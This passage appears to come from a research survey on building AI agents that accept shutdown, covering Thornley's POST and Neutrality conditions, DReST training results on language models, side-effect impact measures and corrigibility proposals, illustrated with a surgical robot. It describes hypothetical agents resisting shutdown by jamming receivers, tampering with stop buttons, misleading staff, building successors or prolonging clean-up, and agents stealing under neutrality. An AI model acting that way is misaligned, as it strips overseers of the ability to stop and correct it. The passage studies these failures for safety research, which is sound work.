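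"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley gives the example of somebody choosing ice cream, who might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No single scale of utility can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, though one is preferred to the other. A POST agent is more extreme, because no improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes it prefer that trajectory to one of a different length.

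An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down, so whatever it chooses, every shutdown time keeps some chance of happening. He argues that such an agent won't give anything up to change the chances of outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, if a wheel decides which ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel.

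Under the resulting condition, called *Neutrality*, the agent chooses an option that is better than another for at least one shutdown time and worse for none, even if the options differ in how likely they make each time. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants paperclips can allow an early shutdown or spend one paperclip resisting it. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip if stopped early and three if stopped late. If it resists, it makes none if stopped early and two if stopped late. Resisting raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%, and the expected number of paperclips from 1.2 to 1.8. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip for either shutdown time.

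Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between the surgical plans, because the fast plan is better if the operation is finished and the staged plan is better if it is interrupted. A stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, does settle it. The agent works out the expected utility of each option for each possible shutdown time, adds these up, and takes the option with the highest total:

total for option X = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + … + uₙ(Xₙ)

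Here X₁ is what the agent expects from option X if it is shut down at time 1, u₁ measures how good that is, and so on for the other times. The probabilities of the shutdown times do not appear.

The total makes sense only if the utilities for different times share a scale. A rule that Thornley calls the *Ramsey Yardstick*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, sets this scale from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose an agent makes money for its user and is equally likely to be shut down early or late. In one gamble it makes a dollar only if the shutdown is early, and in the other only if it is late. If the agent is indifferent between them, a dollar counts the same at both times. Designers can train this indifference by rewarding the agent for choosing at random between the two gambles and, when one gamble's payoff is improved, for always choosing that gamble.

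They can also choose other scales. If a dollar with an early shutdown counts as much as 50 cents with a late one, the agent acts as if an early shutdown were half as likely. The Ramsey Yardstick therefore plays the same role as w in causal indifference. With one shutdown time during the operation and another after it, equal weights again give totals of −900 for the fast plan and 99 for the staged plan, and the staged plan again scores higher once the weight on an interruption is above 1/1,001. The warning about badly chosen weights applies here too.

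Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still make long-term investments but wouldn't try to avoid death. In his example, an agent can earn a dollar now, or nothing now and three dollars later if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to stopping early and to continuing, taking the dollar totals 2 (one in each case) and waiting totals 3 (zero and three), so it invests.

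One worry is that traders could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by leading it through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off, and that the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent could instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Making the aftermath count

POST allows an agent to care about the state it leaves behind but doesn't require it to, because POST places almost no limits on what the agent prefers among trajectories of the same length. The fast plan scores −900 only if the utility function for a shutdown during the operation takes account of the patient left on the table. Suppose the robot values only how much surgery it has completed when the signal comes. Halfway through, it might have completed 55% on the fast plan and 50% on the staged one. If the fast plan is also slightly better when finished,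 it is better for both shutdown times, so Neutrality requires the robot to choose it, whatever the weights.

The definition of "shutdown" also matters. A robot that was neutral about every way of being put out of action might not try to avoid traffic, so Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Being hit by a car then doesn't count. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at step 5. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or none, for an expected utility of 2. If it waits one step, it is sure to earn 3, so it waits.

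Thornley doesn't discuss what the agent does after the signal, but his definition implies that a POST agent can prefer closing the wound to dropping the scalpel. If the signal arrives at the same moment in two trajectories, they have the same length whatever the agent does next. This inference holds only if trajectories continue past the signal. His proof of Neutrality seems to allow that, because it only sorts outcomes by shutdown time and compares them within each group.

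A robot with this kind of concern would still leave the signal alone. Suppose it is committed to the fast plan and can give up one point to jam its receiver, which cuts the chance of a stop during the operation from 50% to 1%. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would jam it, because that raises its expected utility from −450 to 88. The neutral robot wouldn't, because jamming lowers the value of both outcomes, from −1,000 to −1,001 if the operation is interrupted and from 100 to 99 if it finishes.

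The inference has a serious limit, however, because neutrality does not stop the robot from ignoring the signal once it has arrived. At that point, all the robot's remaining options have the same length, including finishing the operation. If it values a finished operation at 100 and a safe early stop at 0, it will finish. The designers must therefore again write a good U_S, one that favours stopping promptly after the signal. If they get it wrong, a hard stop at the end of the wind-down would limit the damage.

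Defining shutdown as the moment the power goes off would remove this gap but create another. Switching off now with the wound open and switching off in ten minutes with the wound closed would then be trajectories of different lengths, so a POST agent would have no preference between them. If it could choose its switch-off time with certainty, it would choose at random. For a surgical robot, it is better to define shutdown by the signal, provided something else makes the robot obey it.

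### The costs of neutrality

Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. In one example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. The chance of being shut down before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. The user can expect about $100 if the agent works and about $3 if it steals. But the agent steals, because stealing leaves the user $1 better off whether shutdown comes before the next step or after it.

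Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will be richer if you haven't paid, whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned with human wishes will sometimes choose badly, and that this one at least lets people shut it down afterwards. They can then retrain it to mind breaking the law, so that it values stealing less than working at both shutdown times.

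These replies work better for theft than for surgery, where the shutdown itself may do the harm. Suppose a rougher technique raises the value of the staged plan by one point whether or not the operation is finished, but alarms the staff so much that the chance of a stop rises from 1% to 50%. The expected value to the patient falls from 98.01 to 50.5, yet the neutral robot still uses it. Retraining may help the next patient, but it is the staged plan that limits the harm to this one, which gives designers a further reason to make the robot give weight to what happens after a stop.

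A neutral robot might also fail to give a useful warning. If telling the operator "the patient is still open" takes any effort and would only delay the shutdown signal, the robot has no reason to do it. It would have a reason if the warning also improved the outcome of a stop at a given time, for instance by bringing a human surgeon to the table.

Another problem is what researchers call *managing the news*. An agent may arrange in advance to resist shutdown if it gets good news, or to seek shutdown if it gets bad news. In Thornley's example, an agent is already guaranteed $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, it earns nothing more and is shut down late. If it lands tails, the agent will probably be shut down early, but it earns another $3 if it isn't. The agent can build a robot that will resist an early shutdown after tails, raising the overall chance of the $3 outcome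 from 10% to 40%. (The paper's description has heads here, but its figures fit tails.) More late shutdowns then come with the extra $3. The average earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, while those given an early one stay at $2, so the agent builds the robot if it is free.

Thornley thinks this is unlikely to matter much in practice. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it will no longer want to spend anything on resistance. If the robot costs $1, the averages become $1 and about $2.33, and the agent doesn't build it. People will probably find the least expensive method easy to notice, since a neutral agent won't spend more on secrecy just to avoid being shut down. If the agent can bind itself at little expense, he expects it mostly to commit to shutting down at once unless the news is extremely good, which he regards as fairly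 benign. But that commitment would harm a patient whose operation had just started to go badly. Counting what happens after shutdown would discourage this, because abandoned patients would lower the value of shutting down early, but it might not always be enough.

A neutral agent can also block its own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient site. A surgical robot might leave an instrument trolley in front of its stop button. Thornley recommends several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

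Another exception arises because surviving an attempt to resist shutdown is evidence that the agent is powerful. The agent may therefore expect to make more paperclips if it resists and survives than if it cooperates and survives, in which case Neutrality no longer leads it to cooperate. Thornley argues that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and rarely succeed.

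### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train POST agents. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times and earns less for choosing a trajectory length that it has already chosen often. In a small grid world, the reward for collecting a coin is:

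λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

The last part, c/m, is the coin's value divided by the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it has chosen. The first part adjusts this for the agent's earlier choices. N is how many times it has chosen that length before, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the agent has made three long runs and one short one, the exponent for another long run is 3 − 4/2 = 1, so the reward is multiplied by 0.9. If the agent chooses a short run instead, the exponent is 1 − 4/2 = −1 and the reward is multiplied by about 1.11.

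The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between long and short runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward chooses the length at random and then collects as many coins as that length allows.

In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can get is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers scored agents on two measures. The *usefulness* score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. The *neutrality* score measures how randomly it chooses the length, from 0 if it always picks the same one to 1 if it picks either of the two with equal probability. The agents learned to do well on both, with little more training than ordinary agents needed to collect coins effectively.

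Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss. An agent that always takes the extra time can collect more coins in total than one that takes it half the time, and adding coins that only a long run can reach can make the difference as large as you like. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because scoring agents on total coins would reward them for preferring longer lives.

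*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied DReST to neural networks in grid worlds and to language models. In grid worlds unseen in training, the DReST agents scored about 0.74 for usefulness, against 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained with the same two learning algorithms but without DReST. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their training worlds too closely.

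The language-model results changed in October 2026, after the researchers found that the order of the options had partly driven the earlier results. They repeated the experiments with larger models and randomly ordered options. The updated version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers four models, each fine-tuned on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, a model analysing data for an economist can shut down after 50,000 steps with work that scores 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps with work that scores 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 and for avoiding the 3 and the 7.

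On new tasks of this kind, the DReST models almost always chose the better work for a given length and scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality. Perfectly random choice would have scored about 0.90 on average, because the researchers sampled only eight answers to each question.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to change when they were shut down, which they had not practised in training. In one scenario, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a brief that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25% but lowers both scores by 2. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the brief is worse at both shutdown times. A follow-up test used cases where the expected gain was small.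 The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores to change the shutdown time.

| Model | Main test, ordinary fine-tuning | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary fine-tuning | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

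DReST reduced the behaviour in every model, but on the main test all four still gave something up to change the shutdown time in about two-thirds of their answers or more. A fully neutral agent would never do so. The improvement doesn't seem to be mere randomness, because two models' rates fell below 50% on the small-gain test, and randomness would only push them towards 50%. The DReST models also nearly always acted sensibly in control scenarios, such as those where changing the shutdown time improved the work.

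No experiment in either paper measured the state an agent left behind after shutdown. The grid-world agents earned points only for coins, and each run ended at shutdown. The language models chose between written descriptions of tasks, with a score for the work delivered, and had nothing to tidy up. The tests also left out choices like the surgical robot's, where one plan is slightly better if nobody interrupts and much worse if somebody does, and the chance of an interruption is the same for both plans. Neutrality+ makes a clear prediction about such choices, which researchers could test with small changes to the same scenarios. For example, a model could choose between two ways of moving a database, one slightly faster and the other leaving the database usable if the move stops halfway.

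## Defining the state an agent should leave

Causal indifference and Neutrality+ both rely on the designers to define a good stop. Soares and colleagues end their paper with an example of how hard that can be. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. But another agent might be halfway through constructing a building when the stop signal comes. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent will have to stay active for hours or days.

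Soares and colleagues don't choose between these options. They do warn against adding a duty to dispose of dangerous materials, because it seems open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*, an outcome that fits the letter of an instruction but not its intention. They mention an experiment in which a program modelled on evolution had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A literal solution may be easier than the intended one, and a more capable agent will find more literal solutions. An agent told to leave no dangerous materials on a building site might tip the solvents into a river. If the designers forbid that, it might decide that the scaffolding is dangerous too and spend weeks removing it. Such an open-ended duty could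 also give the agent a reason to prolong the clean-up.

### Four possible targets

Freezing is the easiest rule to write and to check. In the off-switch test that Leike and colleagues built, an interrupted agent stays in its cell until the round ends. But a surgical robot may be clamping an artery when it has to freeze. If it keeps its grip, the tissue beyond the clamp gets no blood, and if its arms go limp, the artery bleeds. So the designers still have to decide whether "do nothing" means holding on or letting go.

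The robot could instead return everything to its starting state. This often works for data, because software can restore a saved copy. But a robot can't undo an incision, only close it. The starting state may also not be worth restoring, as when the patient came in with a diseased appendix.

A rule that the agent should finish its current step before stopping depends on how large a step is. If a step is a single stitch, a surgical robot may stop with the wound half closed. If it is the whole operation, the stop signal has no effect. The current step may also be the reason for the signal, as when a nurse sees that the robot is about to cut the wrong artery.

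The remaining option is to reach a state from which other people can take over. This is the closest to what the hospital wants, but it depends on facts outside the robot. A resting point in the staged plan may be safe for an hour if a human surgeon is in the next room, but unsafe if the nearest one is a flight away. The robot would need to know who is available, what they can do and how long they will take. Standards for automated vehicles specify a stopped state of this kind, the minimal risk condition, but it doesn't carry over to surgery.

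Designers could list the acceptable states for each job. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* models shutdown this way, as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. The designers choose the set and can add conditions, such as that the agent has shut down without creating other agents elsewhere. The paper's main difficulty is "playing dead", its term for states that closely resemble a safe state but that the agent can leave. Even a tiny change in the agent's surroundings can create such a state, and the paper's guarantee that the agent will shut down then fails. Patients can present a similar problem, since a neatly closed wound with a slow bleed underneath looks much like a safe-stop state.

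### Measuring what has been lost

Writing a list for every job takes a lot of work, and the lists will leave things out. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of how much an agent disturbs the world, which would not require full knowledge of what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped to define low impact so generally that a powerful AI would leave most of the world alone even if given a dangerous goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review the proposals that followed. The wiki entry *low impact* illustrates the aim with the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep pouring water into a cauldron long after it is full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible.

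An *impact measure* turns this into a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the agent's reward at every step. Here d is the distance between the current state of the world and some baseline state, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. Their own version of d is called *relative reachability*:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

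The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline.

Suppose only four later states of a patient matter, and all four are reachable from the baseline. If the surgical robot damages a nerve and puts one of them out of reach, d is 1/4. If it damages a second nerve and puts another state out of reach, d is 1/2. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 as soon as the robot made its first incision. Further damage would then add no penalty, so the measure would give the robot no incentive to be careful.

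Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position. Agents using the cruder measure took the short route, and agents using relative reachability took the longer one.

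*Attainable utility preservation*, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces the states with a set of reward functions and penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could score on them. The functions can be arbitrary, so the designers don't need to know which goals people have. They hope that an action which wrecks something people value will also change the agent's ability to pursue many other goals.

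Both measures count what the *agent* could still achieve if it carried on, which is a serious limitation when the agent might be stopped. Halfway through the fast plan, the surgical robot can still reach the state in which the patient recovers, so the measures show little loss. If somebody then switches the robot off, that state may be impossible for anyone to reach. A measure of the aftermath would have to count what the hospital staff could achieve without the robot.

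### Three baselines

The penalty also depends on the baseline. The table describes the three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues compared, with a typical failure of each and what that failure could mean in surgery.

| Baseline | The current state is compared with | Typical failure | In surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as the agent found it | The agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it | The robot tries to prevent irreversible changes that other staff make |
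| Inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase, then puts it back where it will break | The robot repairs an artery, then has a reason to undo the repair |
| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens a door and leaves it open, and the wind breaks a vase | The robot opens the patient, after which abandoning the patient costs it nothing |

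The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for the diner's meal, because eating is irreversible and the penalty doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from anyone else's. The inaction baseline avoids this, since the diner would have eaten the meal anyway. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a continuing departure from the baseline. In the experiments, agents with several versions of the penalty collected their reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt. Agents whose penalty counted only permanent losses didn't put it back, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

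Leike and colleagues had already pointed out the general problem that doing nothing may have a bad result. An agent may then avoid its task, or complete it and restore the bad result afterwards.

The stepwise baseline removes the motive to put the vase back because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the change happens. By itself, it would miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the breakage. To catch such cases, Krakovna and colleagues use *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once with its latest action and once without it.

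An inaction rollout nearly simulates a hard stop, because the 2018 paper defines doing nothing as having the same effect as turning the agent off. It should therefore be useful for planning a safe stop. But the penalty uses rollouts only to compare one action with doing nothing at that moment, which can give the wrong answer for the two surgical plans.

Suppose the penalty counts only losses, and adds 10 points each time a patient who could safely be left becomes dependent on the robot. The fast plan incurs 10 points at the first incision. From then on, the patient would die if the robot did nothing, so continuing adds no further penalty. A staged plan with three resting points makes the patient dependent four times and incurs 40 points. The robot gets no credit for securing the patient at each resting point, and a penalty on every change would count that against it too. A penalty intended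 to make the robot more careful would therefore favour the fast plan.

### The car on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues recognise a related problem in their conclusion. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, the car will crash at the next bend whenever the agent stops steering, so the default outcome is always a crash. If the agent spills coffee over the seats, the penalty compares a car that has coffee on its seats and then crashes with a car that only crashes. The difference is close to zero, so the agent can be careless with anything that the crash would destroy.

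The same reasoning applies to stopping. If the penalty is measured from the outcome of a hard stop, it can't count the harm that stop does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but they add that this is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Following the road would also not be enough for a stop, because the car would never stop. The default might instead be pulling onto the hard shoulder, but then the designers have to know the safe-stop state before they can measure how far the agent is from it.

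The baseline can also start earlier. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommends comparing the present with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start of the task. In its open-door example, shown in the table, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. With a baseline that runs from the start, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

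This conflicts with the advice in the 2018 paper, where the stepwise baseline performed best overall with both relative reachability and attainable utility. Closing a door and putting a vase back on a conveyor belt both undo an effect, but people want the agent to do only the first. Neither baseline can distinguish the two without some information about what people want.

A baseline from the start of the task helps if the car started out parked, because its default is then a parked car. It helps less if the agent takes over from a human driver at motorway speed, because doing nothing would then have led to a crash. According to the 2020 paper, the bad results of doing nothing shouldn't count against the agent, because the agent didn't cause them. That is reasonable for a diner's meal, but much less so when other people rely on the agent to prevent the harm.

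Impact measures can also affect whether an agent allows itself to be stopped. In another test in the 2018 paper, an agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the round before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised for every change left the switch on, while agents penalised only for losses disabled it, presumably because doing so removed none of their options. But penalising every change also makes it harder for an agent to do anything good, such as when the surgical robot needs to stabilise the patient.

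### Learned resets and later tasks

Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had tried a more direct approach in *Leave No Trace* (2017). Their agent learns two policies, one for doing the task and another for returning the world to its starting condition. The reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those in which the agent usually starts. Training it also produces an estimate of how easily the agent could get back from any state. If the next action would lower that estimate too far, the agent stops the task and lets the reset policy take over.

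Unlike an agent following the fast plan, this one tries never to go beyond the point from which it can recover. The approach also suits a robot that practises the same movement thousands of times, since nobody has to put the equipment back after each attempt. But a robot that must always be able to restore its starting state could never make an incision. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that such a strict constraint would stop an agent from breaking eggs, however large the reward for making an omelette.

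One remedy is to require the agent to keep a defined safe region within reach, instead of its starting state, as some control engineers do with machines. For the surgical robot, that region could be the set of resting points at which a patient can wait, and a robot under this constraint would reject the fast plan. Krakovna and colleagues object that such regions tend to be specific to one task and need a lot of human input. That is a good reason not to rely on them for a general-purpose agent, but the objection is weaker in surgery, where people already put a lot of work into each procedure.

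The 2020 paper generalises the idea of a reset in another way. When the agent finishes its current task, it imagines being given a new, randomly chosen task that starts from the state it has left behind. It earns extra reward according to how quickly it could complete the new task. Returning to the starting state is one of the possible tasks. To keep the agent from snatching the diner's meal so that it can use the food later, the paper adds an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets no extra reward for being able to do a new task sooner than the imaginary one could.

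They compared this design with a reward for reversibility alone, which they credit to Eysenbach and colleagues. Both designs kept the agent from breaking a vase when it could easily walk round it. When the task itself required irreversible steps, the reversibility reward made no difference, because the agent lost it whatever it did. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, agents with the reversibility reward caused three side effects per round, as many as agents with no extra reward. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on this puzzle, but a neural network approximation averaged about one side effect per round.

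The method is close to a design for safe stopping because, at every step, the agent acts as if there were a small fixed chance (1% in the exact version) that the current task ends there. It therefore has a reason to keep the world in reasonable order throughout. Its actions can't change that chance, just as a causally indifferent agent can't change the weight w. The drawback is again that the agent imagines doing the next task itself. If designers had it imagine a human surgeon doing that task instead, the extra reward would favour the staged plan, because a surgeon can take over at a resting point but may be unable to do so halfway through the fast plan. To calculate that reward, though, the robot would need a good model of what surgeons can do.

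Robot planners have also begun to take later tasks into account. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to move block A to a red area, then block B to a blue area, then block C to a green one. A short-sighted planner puts a white block in the blue area during the first task and has to move it again for the second. The anticipatory planner puts the white block in a white area, which takes slightly more effort at first. As in the staged plan, a little extra effort now leaves things in better order for whatever comes next, but here the same robot does the next task.

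### Plans that people can call off

All these measures score the states that an agent passes through. A designer can also apply the requirement to the agent's plan. Yudkowsky defines abortable plans as those that "can readily be switched to having very low net impact on the world". The part of the plan already carried out and the abort procedure should together have minimal impact, and the agent should need to do little more once it is told to abort. The agent must therefore design the abort procedure along with the plan, as the AI in his example does when it builds car-painting machines that can destroy themselves.

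No operation strictly meets this condition, because every operation leaves a wound. Low net impact can also be the wrong aim. If a robot is halfway through removing a burst appendix, sewing the patient up with the appendix still inside may change the least and do the most harm. The useful part of the definition for surgery is that the agent must work out before starting how it would stop. The end point would have to be a state in which the patient can safely wait, and somebody still has to specify that state.

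The researcher Paul Christiano also discusses cleaning up in his reply to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), a post in which Yudkowsky invited others to list principles for correctable AI. Christiano ranks several ways an agent might respond to a request to turn off. The best is to turn off promptly and clean up by shutting down other systems. Turning off without cleaning up is worse, and deliberately leaving debris is worse still. The worst is to overpower the person who made the request, although an agent that did so might get the highest score, because nobody could lower it. He thinks this gap separates correctable behaviour from uncorrectable behaviour quite sharply. His version of cleaning up covers an agent's other systems but not, for example, a patient it was operating on.

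*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) argues that designers shouldn't need separate rules for low impact, obedience and shutdown. Under its proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), an AI model's overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it (Potham and Harms, 2025). For Harms, this includes the power to put right the consequences of the agent's actions. An agent that left a mess nobody could clear up would therefore have failed at its main goal, even if it had shut down at once.

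Harms illustrates the idea with short stories about an agent and its owner. In one, the agent is painting a car when the owner tells it to shut down. It begins to put the brushes away while asking whether it should stop immediately or tidy up first to avoid a mess. The owner lets it tidy up, and then it shuts down. In another, the owner orders it into a coma from which it may never wake. It obeys without protest, because any wish to argue might come from a fault in its reasoning.

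Neither story includes the explicit rule in Yudkowsky's definition that plans must be stoppable from the outset. Harms expects stoppable plans to follow from a general preference for actions that people can reverse. For example, when the owner asks for drawings of cats, the agent decides not to build a factory, partly because a factory would be hard to undo. A surgical robot with the same preference would have a reason to choose the staged plan, since the staff could correct its mistakes at each resting point.

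It is uncertain whether anyone can build such an agent. Harms has since added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the attempt to express the idea mathematically "failed catastrophically", and in November 2025 published a further list of serious flaws. One reader replied that a formula matters little for the way companies train models today. But there was little evidence from training either. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, and was looking for collaborators to do some.

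Asking the owner is a sensible way to decide what to do with wet paint, but it works less well for an open artery, when the person at the button may have a few seconds to answer and may not know what the robot is holding. A hospital could settle the question before the first incision. The robot would propose points in the operation where it could stop, and the surgeons would decide which were acceptable and how long a patient could safely wait at each.

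## When concern for the aftermath becomes a reason to resist shutdown

Even if surgeons have approved a robot's resting points, the robot's concern for reaching them can lead it to resist being stopped. Before a stop signal comes, it may try to prevent the signal because stopping would leave the patient worse off. After the signal, it may spend far too long making the patient safe. It may also choose a plan so dangerous to interrupt that nobody dares to press the button.

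### A reason to prevent the signal

A robot that simply maximises expected utility, with no correcting term, has a *stake* in not being stopped, which is the number of points it would lose if somebody stopped it. On the fast plan, a finished operation is worth 100 and an interrupted one −1,000, so the stake is 1,100. On the staged plan, it is 99. If the chance of a stop is 5%, a robot committed to the fast plan would give up as much as 55 points to rule out a stop, while one committed to the staged plan would give up at most 4.95.

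A robot that cared only about finishing, and not about the patient, would have a stake of 100 on the fast plan. Concern for the aftermath adds the other 1,000. On the staged plan that concern adds nothing, so the whole stake of 99 comes from the value of finishing. Preparation therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown that comes from caring about the patient, but it leaves the motive that comes from wanting to finish, which almost any task gives an agent.

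The robot would have no stake in whether it was stopped if stopping were as good as finishing. This might happen if a human surgeon in the next room could complete the staged operation equally well, so that an interruption was worth 99, the same as finishing. But if the surgeon were a little better than the robot, and an interruption was worth 101, the robot would have a reason to get itself stopped. Its incentive to avoid or seek shutdown would therefore depend on the skill of the surgeon on duty.

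Thornley's first theorem shows why a smaller stake is not enough. In its setting, tampering with the button changes only the chance of a press. Suppose the robot can cut that chance from 5% to 1%. This raises its expected utility from 45 to 89 on the fast plan and from 94.05 to 98.01 on the staged plan, so it tampers on either plan. The result depends mainly on one of Thornley's six conditions, which says that if an agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the better outcome. This holds however small the preference is, so the robot tampers as reliably when the outcomes differ by 99 points as when they differ by 1,100.

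This is partly because the agent gives up nothing by tampering in that setting. Thornley's third theorem covers cases where tampering requires a sacrifice. Any useful agent must sometimes accept a loss now for a larger gain later. He proves that if an agent that does this has complete and consistent preferences, it will sometimes also accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. In his example, an agent gives up the chance to discover 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and discover 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

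When tampering loses a robot points, its decision to tamper depends on how much it would lose by being stopped. If removing a 5% chance of a stop takes 10 points, a robot on the fast plan will do it, since it gains 55, but a robot on the staged plan won't. Preparation can therefore help to keep a robot from tampering, provided that people make the loss from tampering large enough. Thornley also considers making agents less patient, so that they would give up less to influence a later shutdown. This would make them less useful, and an impatient surgical robot would also give little weight to bleeding that starts an hour after it stops.

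Designers could instead train the robot to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident in the result. A robot that has learned not to block the button might still mislead the staff, make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh a large gain from tampering. Suppose the dislike subtracts 200 points from the value of tampering, and a surgeon is reaching for the button, so a stop is almost certain. The dislike would restrain a robot on the staged plan, which has 99 points at stake, but not one on the fast plan, which has 1,100.

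### A clean-up with no end

A robot that cares about the patient has a reason to keep working after the shutdown signal comes. *Human Control* describes an ideal shutdown as one in which the agent stops influencing the world and responsibly returns control to the user. These aims can conflict, because returning control responsibly may take time, during which the agent continues to influence the world. For example, the paper says it may be dangerous to directly switch off a system in charge of an electricity network.

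Suppose the robot has closed the wound and thinks there is a 1% chance of a slow bleed underneath. Missing a bleed would lose 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 10. If each further check halves the remaining doubt, the first check is worth 5 points, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. The value of another check never reaches zero, so a robot that gives no weight to delay will keep checking forever, without wishing to survive or neglecting the patient.

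A fixed deadline is safer than deducting points for the robot's time, because the deduction relies on the robot's own estimate of the remaining danger, which may be what has gone wrong. With a deduction of one point per check, the robot would stop after the third check. If it wrongly put the chance of a bleed at 50%, it would make eight checks under the same deduction.

Biyani and colleagues list time-bounded objectives among the proposals for removing an agent's incentive to resist shutdown. The agent's utility function counts only what happens before a set time. After that time, nothing the agent does can raise its utility, so it has no reason to keep running. Before then, it still has a reason to resist being stopped. It may also use the remaining time to pursue tiny improvements, or to build a successor if that makes success slightly more likely.

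A more basic defect of this design for a wind-down is that the time limit removes the robot's concern for the aftermath along with its reason to stay on. If its utility counts nothing after the tenth minute, the robot has no reason to prefer a patient who recovers to one who is stable at the tenth minute and dies at the twentieth.

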